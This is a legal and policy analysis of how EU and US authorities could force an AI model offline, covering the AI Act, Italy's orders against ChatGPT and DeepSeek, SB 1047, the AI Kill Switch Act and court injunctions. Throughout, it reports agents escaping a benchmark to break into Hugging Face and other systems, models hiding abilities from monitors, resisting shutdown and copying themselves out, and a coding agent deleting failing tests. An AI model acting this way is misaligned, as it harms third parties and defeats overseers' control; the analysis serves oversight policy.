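The implementing regulation gives the Commission a more forceful power, which it can use before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission may order interim measures, including preventing a model "from being made available on the market". It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the act. The regulation sets no time limit on the ban. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

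This is the only power over models that would be fast enough for the Friday-evening example. The Commission would still have to identify an apparent breach of the act. Agents entering systems without permission would be strong evidence of danger, but if the developer had tested the model carefully and reported the incident at once, the Commission would have to argue that the developer's safeguards were too weak for the risk. The disagreement between the outside experts would matter less than in a full case, because the Commission would not yet have to prove the breach.

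A developer would have a serious argument that the regulation is invalid on this point. The AI Act authorises the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, but does not expressly empower it to ban models in the meantime. EU law does not let the Commission add important new powers when it writes such procedures.

The Commission's best precedent is the *Camera Care* case of 1980. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation it was enforcing did not mention them. The Court reasoned that a company could otherwise do lasting damage before the Commission finished its investigation. The same reasoning applies well to a dangerous AI model. But the competition regulation let the Commission require companies to end an infringement, while Article 93 only lets it request measures. A judge might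 therefore decide that the Commission cannot order interim measures under Article 93.

It is also unclear what would happen if a developer ignored an interim ban. Article 101 does not list this as a separate offence. The Commission would have to fine the developer for the underlying breach of the act, or argue that the ban counted as a measure under Article 93.

### How long would a contested case take?

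Except in urgent cases, the Commission must give the developer a chance to respond before requesting a withdrawal. Article 94, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. Article 18 requires the authority to give reasons and allow at least 10 working days for a reply. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

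A fine takes longer because the Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings, gives it at least 21 days to reply and lets the provider's lawyers and experts see the evidence. Under the implementing regulation, periods start on the next working day, so the period for a letter sent on Saturday morning would normally start on Monday. The provider can also ask for more time.

The shortest times in the table come from these rules and the rules of the EU courts. The likely times are estimates that assume the developer fights at every stage.

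| Step | Shortest time | Likely time in a contested case |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent ban | No minimum | A few days to two weeks |
| Information request | No minimum | Two to six weeks |
| Evaluation | No minimum | One to four months |
| Withdrawal request | 10 working days for the developer's reply, unless urgent | One to two months after the evaluation |
| Fine | 21 days after preliminary findings, plus time to reach a decision | One to two years |
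| Court decision on suspending a measure | A few days for a provisional order | Two to four months |
| Final judgment | No minimum | Two years or more |

By these estimates, an ordinary case would take roughly three to eight months from the first questions to a request for withdrawal. The estimate for fines draws on cases under other EU technology laws. The Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined them 13 months later. It first fined X under the Digital Services Act almost two years after opening that case.

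A developer that wants to overturn a withdrawal request or an urgent ban has two months, plus ten days for distance, to sue in the General Court in Luxembourg. Suing does not suspend the measure, so the developer must separately ask the court's president to suspend it. The developer has to show that its case has some merit and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The president then weighs that harm against the public interest. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable because money can usually make up for it later, so the developer would do better to show that it would permanently lose its place in the market.

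The president can temporarily suspend a measure within days, even before hearing from the Commission, but a full decision on suspension usually takes months. Amazon asked in July 2023 for relief from some of its duties under the Digital Services Act, and in late September the president suspended its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. ByteDance asked in November 2023 to suspend its designation under the Digital Markets Act and lost in February 2024. An AI developer would probably have a better claim of irreparable harm than either company, because its model would be off the market, but the public interest in keeping it off could also be stronger.

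### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office started with a small technical staff, and its evaluation unit had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its enforcement powers will not cover models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay excludes few of the frontier models of late 2026, most of which are much newer.

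The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within weeks, although officials had told developers to expect persuasion first. The Commission's FAQ answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls technical dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to Saturday 29 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the more likely date of Monday 24 August. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first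 requests for information* says each was titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 nevertheless requires model providers to answer.

The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic led the AI Office to ask more specific questions. On Friday 6 November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but her officials lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming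 harder to monitor.

It is uncertain how much of this the act covers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the act applies to models that escape a testing environment. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a power to take models off the market would be of little use against it.

In an open letter to the European Council, described by Uuk, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU's national leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules. They want the information requests to lead to every further step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. On 1 December, Virkkunen promised to use the Commission's powers fully. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) quotes her as saying that providers may not continue developing,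 selling or using a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable. That prohibition appears most clearly in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed. The act itself requires them to assess and mitigate the risks, so the Commission would have to argue that continuing with an unacceptable risk breaches that duty.

### Stronger powers over AI systems

A chatbot or an AI agent is a system, and authorities, usually national ones, have clearer powers to remove systems than models. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has good reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the act, the authority requires the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority can ban the system from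 its national market.

Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must also take appropriate measures. If any of them objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notification to decide whether the ban was justified. For uses of AI that the act prohibits outright, the two periods are 30 and 60 days. The national ban can start before either period ends, so a system may be illegal in France while still on sale in Germany.

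Article 80 lets an authority challenge a provider's claim that its system is not "high-risk", the act's category for uses such as hiring and policing. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. These powers would not help much with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody uses for high-risk purposes.

The omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved many important cases from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The older text of Article 75, in *EU AI Act*, already let the AI Office supervise a system built by the same company as its model. The amended text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems and extends this to systems built by the same corporate group as their model and to those that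 form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities keep control of some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts.

ChatGPT and the Claude app therefore now fall under the AI Office. If another company builds a cybersecurity agent on Claude, a national authority would normally supervise it. In the Friday-evening example, that authority could try to remove the customer's product and leave the model available to everyone else. If it suspected the developer's own app, it would have to refer the matter to the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

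The omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over these systems that the Commission lacks over models. The AI Office can order corrective action and charge a company for each day it fails to comply, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For the developer with a turnover of €73 billion, that would be about €10 million a day. The payments would take more than seven months to reach the maximum fine of €2.19 billion, but the company could end them only by complying.

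If a serious risk remains and nothing else works, Regulation 2019/1020 allows the AI Office to require a company to remove content from a website or app and, if the company refuses, to require internet companies to restrict access. This is close to the power over third parties that the rules on models lack.

Finding a rule that the system has broken is difficult. The omnibus delayed most requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, including the requirement for a stop function. Until then, a general chatbot mainly has to obey the transparency rules and the act's prohibitions. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have included a ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The AI Office could fairly easily act against an app that does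 this, but it would be harder to show that an app whose agents break into other companies' networks violates the current rules. The office could try to rely on its general power to eliminate risks, but the developer would argue that the office must first identify a violation. The order would also cover only the app, so other businesses could still use the model through the API.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

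Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, against two AI chatbots. On 20 March 2023, a software fault at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

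The Garante relied on Article 58 of the GDPR, which allows a temporary or permanent limit on processing, "including a ban". ChatGPT could not answer Italians without processing their data, so the Garante did not need to order it offline. OpenAI blocked access from Italy by 1 April. The US export letter had a similar effect on Anthropic, but OpenAI could confine its shutdown to one country because an internet address roughly indicates a user's location. Some Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide that location.

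On 11 April, the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a different legal basis for training, and let people object to the training or have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to ask Italian users their age when the service reopened, run a public information campaign, and prepare a better age-check system for later that year. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks offline in Italy, when OpenAI had made enough of the changes.

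The DeepSeek order of January 2025 was even quicker but had less effect. On 28 January, the Garante asked the Chinese developer what personal data it collected and where it stored that data, and gave it 20 days to answer. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately and opened an investigation.

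People in Italy could no longer download the app, but many could still use DeepSeek's website or a copy of the app they already had. The order also did not affect copies of DeepSeek's open weights. The Garante's announcement did not list steps for returning, as it had for OpenAI, which is unsurprising given that DeepSeek denied that it had to follow the law.

### Why data protection law moved faster

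The main reason is that the Garante had much less to prove. It could see from OpenAI's website that important information was missing and that nobody was checking ages. It did not have to test the model or show that ChatGPT might cause a disaster. Almost any online chatbot processes personal data, so a limit on processing effectively shuts it down, even when the regulator's complaint is about a privacy notice. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to connect a model's behaviour to a breach of technical duties, which is much more likely to require evaluating the model.

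The Garante also had fewer people to consult. Its president signed the ChatGPT order alone under an emergency procedure, and the other members confirmed it later. OpenAI had no European subsidiary responsible for ChatGPT at the time, so each national authority could act on its own. DeepSeek was in the same position in 2025. The Commission's urgent ban could in theory be as fast as the Italian orders, but officials would have to defend an untested power against a developer with strong reasons to fight it.

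Italy would find it harder to repeat its ChatGPT order today. OpenAI and Anthropic now provide their services in Europe through Irish companies, so Ireland's regulator normally takes the lead on privacy complaints. Other countries can still intervene in urgent cases, but only on their own territory and for up to three months. The Irish regulator can also act quickly. In August 2024, it went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. In the Friday-evening example, agents using other people's passwords might well expose personal data, but the Irish regulator would have to show that the developer was responsible for processing that data. The developer would argue that its customer was responsible.

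## Must developers be able to shut a model down?

No law in force in the United States appears to require developers to maintain the ability to shut down a frontier model. Such a duty is separate from the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed the duty without granting that power, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The federal AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations of November 2026 would include both, but neither is law.

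### SB 1047 and its "full shutdown"

State senator Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Its drafts required developers, before they started training such a model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, such as versions adapted for a particular customer. The duty therefore applied even to models that had never left the company. Cloud companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model also had to be able to cut off the customer's training runs and models.

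The developer would have decided when to use the switch. Its written safety protocol would have had to describe the conditions under which it would shut a model down, but no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The attorney general would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

The main exception was that a full shutdown covered only what the developer itself controlled. Wiener added this limit by amendment after the early wording alarmed companies that publish their weights, since they cannot stop copies that others have downloaded. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the bill did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

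Even after the amendment, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if they feared that someone could delete them. This fear was mostly misplaced under the final wording, which did not require developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. The exception's weakness was that a developer could shrink its shutdown duty by giving the weights away. SB 1047 dealt with this only indirectly, by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

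*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Opponents said it contained technically infeasible requirements. The bill passed both chambers comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto letter, quoted in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025), he accepted that California might need its own rules but insisted that they rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

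### What the laws already passed require

The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto came out in June 2025 and, according to Jackson, did not mention a kill switch. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, followed that autumn. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law also requires them to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. But it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

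SB 53 might still help enforce a voluntary promise. A large developer whose published framework promised a shutdown under certain conditions could face a fine for leaving the model running, though it can avoid that risk by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closely modelled on SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident but, like SB 53, creates no shutdown duty. Illinois has passed SB 315, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) lists among the laws similar to California's. This suggests that Illinois also requires developers to publish and report, but not to build a shutdown mechanism.

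The EU explicitly requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, but not the models inside them. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires an organisation using the system to suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a company used a frontier model to screen job applicants, its staff would need a way to halt the screening tool, but halting it would not affect the model's other customers. Most of these rules will not apply until December 2027.

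The AI Act does not require a stop button for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones must reduce systemic risks, which seems hard to do responsibly without some way to withdraw a model. The European approach is nearly the reverse of SB 1047, because the Commission can request a withdrawal and back the request with fines, but developers have no express duty to prepare for a withdrawal.

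### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security new powers, which the Secretary would exercise through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence arm. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

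The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic meet this definition. AWS might too, because it runs Claude on its own servers through Bedrock and sells access to it. The definition probably excludes data-centre owners that only rent out servers, well-funded laboratories that have never sold anything, and companies that only publish weights for others to download.

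Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Officials would consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work affects national security, and how developers make their weights available. The department could therefore extend the law to some companies that the bill's wording leaves out.

Another rule, also due within 90 days, would require covered companies to maintain the controls. They would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version or a backup. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping a training run.

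The bill also does not require anyone to test the controls in advance. Officials would check compliance after an order, through an audit, an inspection or the system's records. A separate clause excuses a "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Congress presumably meant this for minor faults, but a developer whose controls failed in an emergency could try to rely on it.

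An order would require a "covered incident", which has to happen outside red-teaming (a deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. Any of the following would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
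- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last category is by far the broadest, because it has no minimum level of harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system that defies instructions in critical infrastructure or obtains its own weights without permission. But a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished could arguably meet the general definition. Deliberate misuse is harder to fit under that definition. If a criminal told a model to attack a hospital and the model obeyed, the government would have to argue that the criminal was not an "operator", a word the bill does not define.

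The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but neither could veto it. The order could include any of the required controls if the action was proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to tell affected users and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The bill sets no time limit on an order and does not say what a company must do to have it lifted. To reverse a mistaken shutdown, the company would have to persuade the Secretary or a court.

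A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the shutdown would continue in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Judges can usually suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the bill removes that power. This is a considerable improvement on the export-control route used against Anthropic, where Congress has restricted judicial review. But the bill offers review only to the company that received the order, not to a customer like Legion LegalTech.

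Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Even the higher penalty may not deter a large developer. One with $73 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $200 million a day, ten times the maximum penalty. The department would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the penalty. The Secretary's more effective option would be to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order.

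### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill's sponsors think developers must be able to shut a model down. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they said the bill addressed the problems caused by the July breach and by the advanced hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Commerce had used an export law to shut down. But the published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the breach, so its drafters are unlikely to have had the breach in mind. The draft's wording also fits the breach poorly.

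The biggest obstacle is the exclusion of structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark when they broke out, so the company could argue that everything they did was part of a test. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment". The government's reading seems better, since a testing exclusion makes little sense if it protects attacks on outsiders. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer facing a shutdown would have good reason to contest that reading.

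The bill probably covers both models, even though one was unreleased. A covered company has to offer "such technology" to customers and earn revenue from it. If those words mean the general class of expensive AI systems, OpenAI qualifies because of its other products, and the bill then applies to its unreleased models too. If they mean the particular model, no unreleased model would count, and even a newly launched one would be exempt until it had a full year of sales, which Congress can hardly have intended.

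The government would still need to show that a covered incident had occurred. Nobody died in the breach, and a finding of $100 million in damage would have been hard to support, so the government would probably have had to call the breach a loss of control. OpenAI could say that it had asked the agents to solve the benchmark and that they were pursuing that goal by unacceptable means. The government would reply that breaking into another company to look for the answers was a goal of its own. The bill does not define the difference between a goal and the steps a system takes towards it, and that distinction may decide many cases involving AI agents.

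The bill would not have stopped the attack, even on a favourable reading. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until a week after it was over, and the bill would then have given the company 15 days, until 4 August, to report the breach. An order could have kept the models out of use during the investigation, but OpenAI had already paused much of that work on its own initiative.

The bill fits the Fable 5 case even less well. Commerce acted because researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. No public evidence showed that the model had escaped control or caused the harm the bill describes, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had no covered incident on which to base an order. In June, the bill would have required only that Anthropic be able to take the model down, which it already could.

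In the Friday-evening example, the dispute over the logs would also be a legal dispute. If the customer's security team is right, agents are logging in with other people's passwords during ordinary commercial use, and the Secretary can probably call it a loss of control. If the developer's engineers are right that the logs show a badly configured test, the exclusion may apply. The bill sets no standard of proof, so a Secretary who believed the security team could issue an order that evening, before the dispute was settled.

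### California's recommendations

Newsom returned to the idea two years after his veto, following the summer's break-ins. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, cites cases in which AI agents defeated their developers' security. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order gave state agencies until 16 November to advise whether a legal requirement for a kill switch, with independent checks that it kept working, would be technically feasible and effective. The order did not require anyone to install one.

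California's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's recommendations go beyond shutdowns and would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors.

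| | Federal AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an order | A listed incident that has already occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
| Developer's chance to act first | Not required | The state steps in if the developer cannot or will not contain the danger |
| Training runs | Not mentioned | Developers must prepare to halt them |
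| Advance tests of the shutdown | None | Regular tests by independent bodies |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe |
| How an order ends | Not specified | The state lifts it once the imminent danger has passed |

California's proposal would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but they would need stronger evidence. An order would take effect immediately, before any court review, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The developer could then ask a judge to suspend the order temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

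On that Friday evening, California would have trouble claiming "compelling evidence" because the outside experts disagreed. It would also have trouble showing that a complete shutdown was the least restrictive measure if blocking one customer's agents might be enough. The state would probably act against that customer first and go further if the intrusions continued.

The proposed tests would fill the most obvious gap in the federal bill. Al Bayan reports that they would check whether an advanced model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A switch that works on an idle model in a demonstration might fail when the model is running thousands of agents, so a useful test would have to resemble real operation. Such a test would probably also interrupt some real service, which developers will not welcome.

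Finding qualified testers may take time. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, creates a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, but the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the application criteria. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers they want to keep working with. According to a CalMatters story carried by the Long Beach Post, the panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence.

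The state's power would be least useful when a developer cannot contain the danger, because ordering the same developer to try again would achieve nothing. The report expects developers to coordinate their shutdown plans with cloud providers, which should help. Legislators would still have to decide whether the state could send an order directly to a cloud company or data centre. SB 1047's rules for computing providers might have made such orders practical.

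None of this is binding yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. By 1 December he was talking about issuing an executive order the following week to "amplify" the draft bills. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) says the order would let agencies start administrative work early so they would be ready if the bills passed. The order could allow testers to be certified sooner, but it would not give California the power to shut down a private company's model.

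Newsom said four legislators, whom he did not name, have drafted bills based on the report. A special session would allow the legislation to take effect immediately. But the new legislature takes its seats on 7 December, and CalMatters thinks Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, is more likely to decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law" and said he would build on the report, so the final conditions could differ from its recommendations.

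### Misuse, false assurance and competition

An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. The federal bill defines lost control vaguely and sets no standard of proof or deadline for ending an order, which would give the Secretary considerable leverage over a company that has displeased the administration. Lieu responds that the government has already shut down two models by "awkwardly" using an export law, and that a clear authority and process would be better. He is right about the process, since his bill at least requires a finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. Its sponsors could meet much of the objection by adopting California's rule that an order ends when the danger does.

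The opposite worry is that a kill switch would reassure people without protecting them. In his 2024 veto letter, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it ignored smaller models. A switch also doesn't stop people from running stolen weights or downloaded copies. *California will need more than a 'kill switch'*, an October 2026 guest commentary in CalMatters, cautioned against relying on a switch alone. Some of the federal bill's supporters largely agree. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. His point supports having a switch, but only a tested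 one that works without the model's cooperation.

Opponents of SB 1047 called it a threat to innovation, and a shutdown order could cause a company lasting commercial damage if its customers moved to a competitor. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the federal bill, replied that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers will trust developers who can stop their agents. That is a plausible argument for keeping a shutdown capability. OpenAI and Anthropic already largely have one, and the bill would require it only of companies with very large revenues. The argument is less of an answer to companies worried about when an official might order them to shut a model down.

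The sponsors' polling has the same limitation. They cite a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the sponsors describe it, the question was about whether developers should have that capability. Voters might be more divided over letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

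## Can courts or the power grid stop a model if its developer refuses?

A US judge can order a developer to take a model offline and punish the developer for refusing, but a developer that fights the order could keep the model online for months. No official has clear legal power to cut off electricity to stop an AI system.

### Who can sue

| Who sues | Likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
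| A state attorney general | Public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a whole community's safety or rights); unfair or deceptive business practices | Applying broad, old laws to AI |
| The Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | For unfairness, showing substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits |
| A victim of a break-in, such as a hospital | Computer intrusion | Showing that the developer intended the intrusion |
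| A campaign group | Public nuisance or unfair practices | Showing that the group itself suffered a loss |

The main federal law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a victim ask for an injunction if the break-in cost at least $5,000 in a year, interfered with medical care or threatened public safety. A hospital under attack by AI agents could easily show one of these. But the act targets people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and it bars claims over negligently designed software. The hospital would therefore have a better case against the customer who ran the agents than against the model's developer.

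The hospital might also get a narrower order than it wanted. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said a federal injunction should give the plaintiffs complete relief and go no further. If blocking one customer's agents would protect the hospital, a judge would have little reason to cut off everyone else. An attorney general sues on behalf of the public, so can more easily justify a general shutdown.

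Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reports that nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a California court on 12 November, seeking a broader order that would freeze the development of advanced AI. California's unfair-competition law normally lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. If the nonprofits rely on that law, they could argue that they diverted staff time to respond to the companies' conduct, which the state's Supreme Court accepted as a qualifying loss in 2023.

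### How quickly a judge can act

To get a temporary restraining order from a federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. In the Friday-evening example, irreparable harm would be fairly easy to show if the agents really were entering more systems by the hour. The outside experts' disagreement would make it harder to show that the plaintiff was likely to win, and the judge would also have to consider the thousands of businesses that would lose access to the model.

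A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the developer, if sworn evidence shows that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once, for up to 14 more, without the developer's consent. A private plaintiff, such as a hospital, usually has to post security in case the order turns out to be wrong, and few hospitals could cover a frontier developer's lost revenue.

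California's state courts normally require notice by 10 a.m. on the court day before an emergency hearing. Lawyers who started work on Friday evening would get a hearing on Tuesday, unless they convinced the court that circumstances were exceptional. After granting a temporary order, the court must hold a fuller hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. At that hearing, a 1983 ruling gives the attorney general an advantage. If the state is likely to win under a law that expressly allows injunctions, the judge presumes that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant. The developer can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

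The music-sharing service Napster shows that a popular online service can stay online for almost a year after a court first rules against it. Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and a federal judge in San Francisco ordered it to stop sharing their songs in July 2000. An appeals court suspended the order two days later. Napster went offline only in July 2001, while it was repairing its copyright filter. The judge then told it to stay offline until the filter worked completely, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2002. A judge could demand equally strict safeguards from an AI developer, but the developer might also stay online for months before then.

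Once an order is in force, disobeying it can be very expensive. In 2023, Twitter was three days late in handing over records from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 a day, doubling daily, so Twitter owed $350,000. Two weeks of defiance would have cost about $819 million. Judges can also jail people who refuse to carry out an order. The specific penalty for violating an injunction under California's unfair-competition law is much smaller, at most $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A state judge enforcing such an injunction would therefore probably have to rely on the threat of jail.

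### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair-competition laws. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control of these tests. It claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

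California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state alleges that some agents entered foreign government databases containing health information and that others gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

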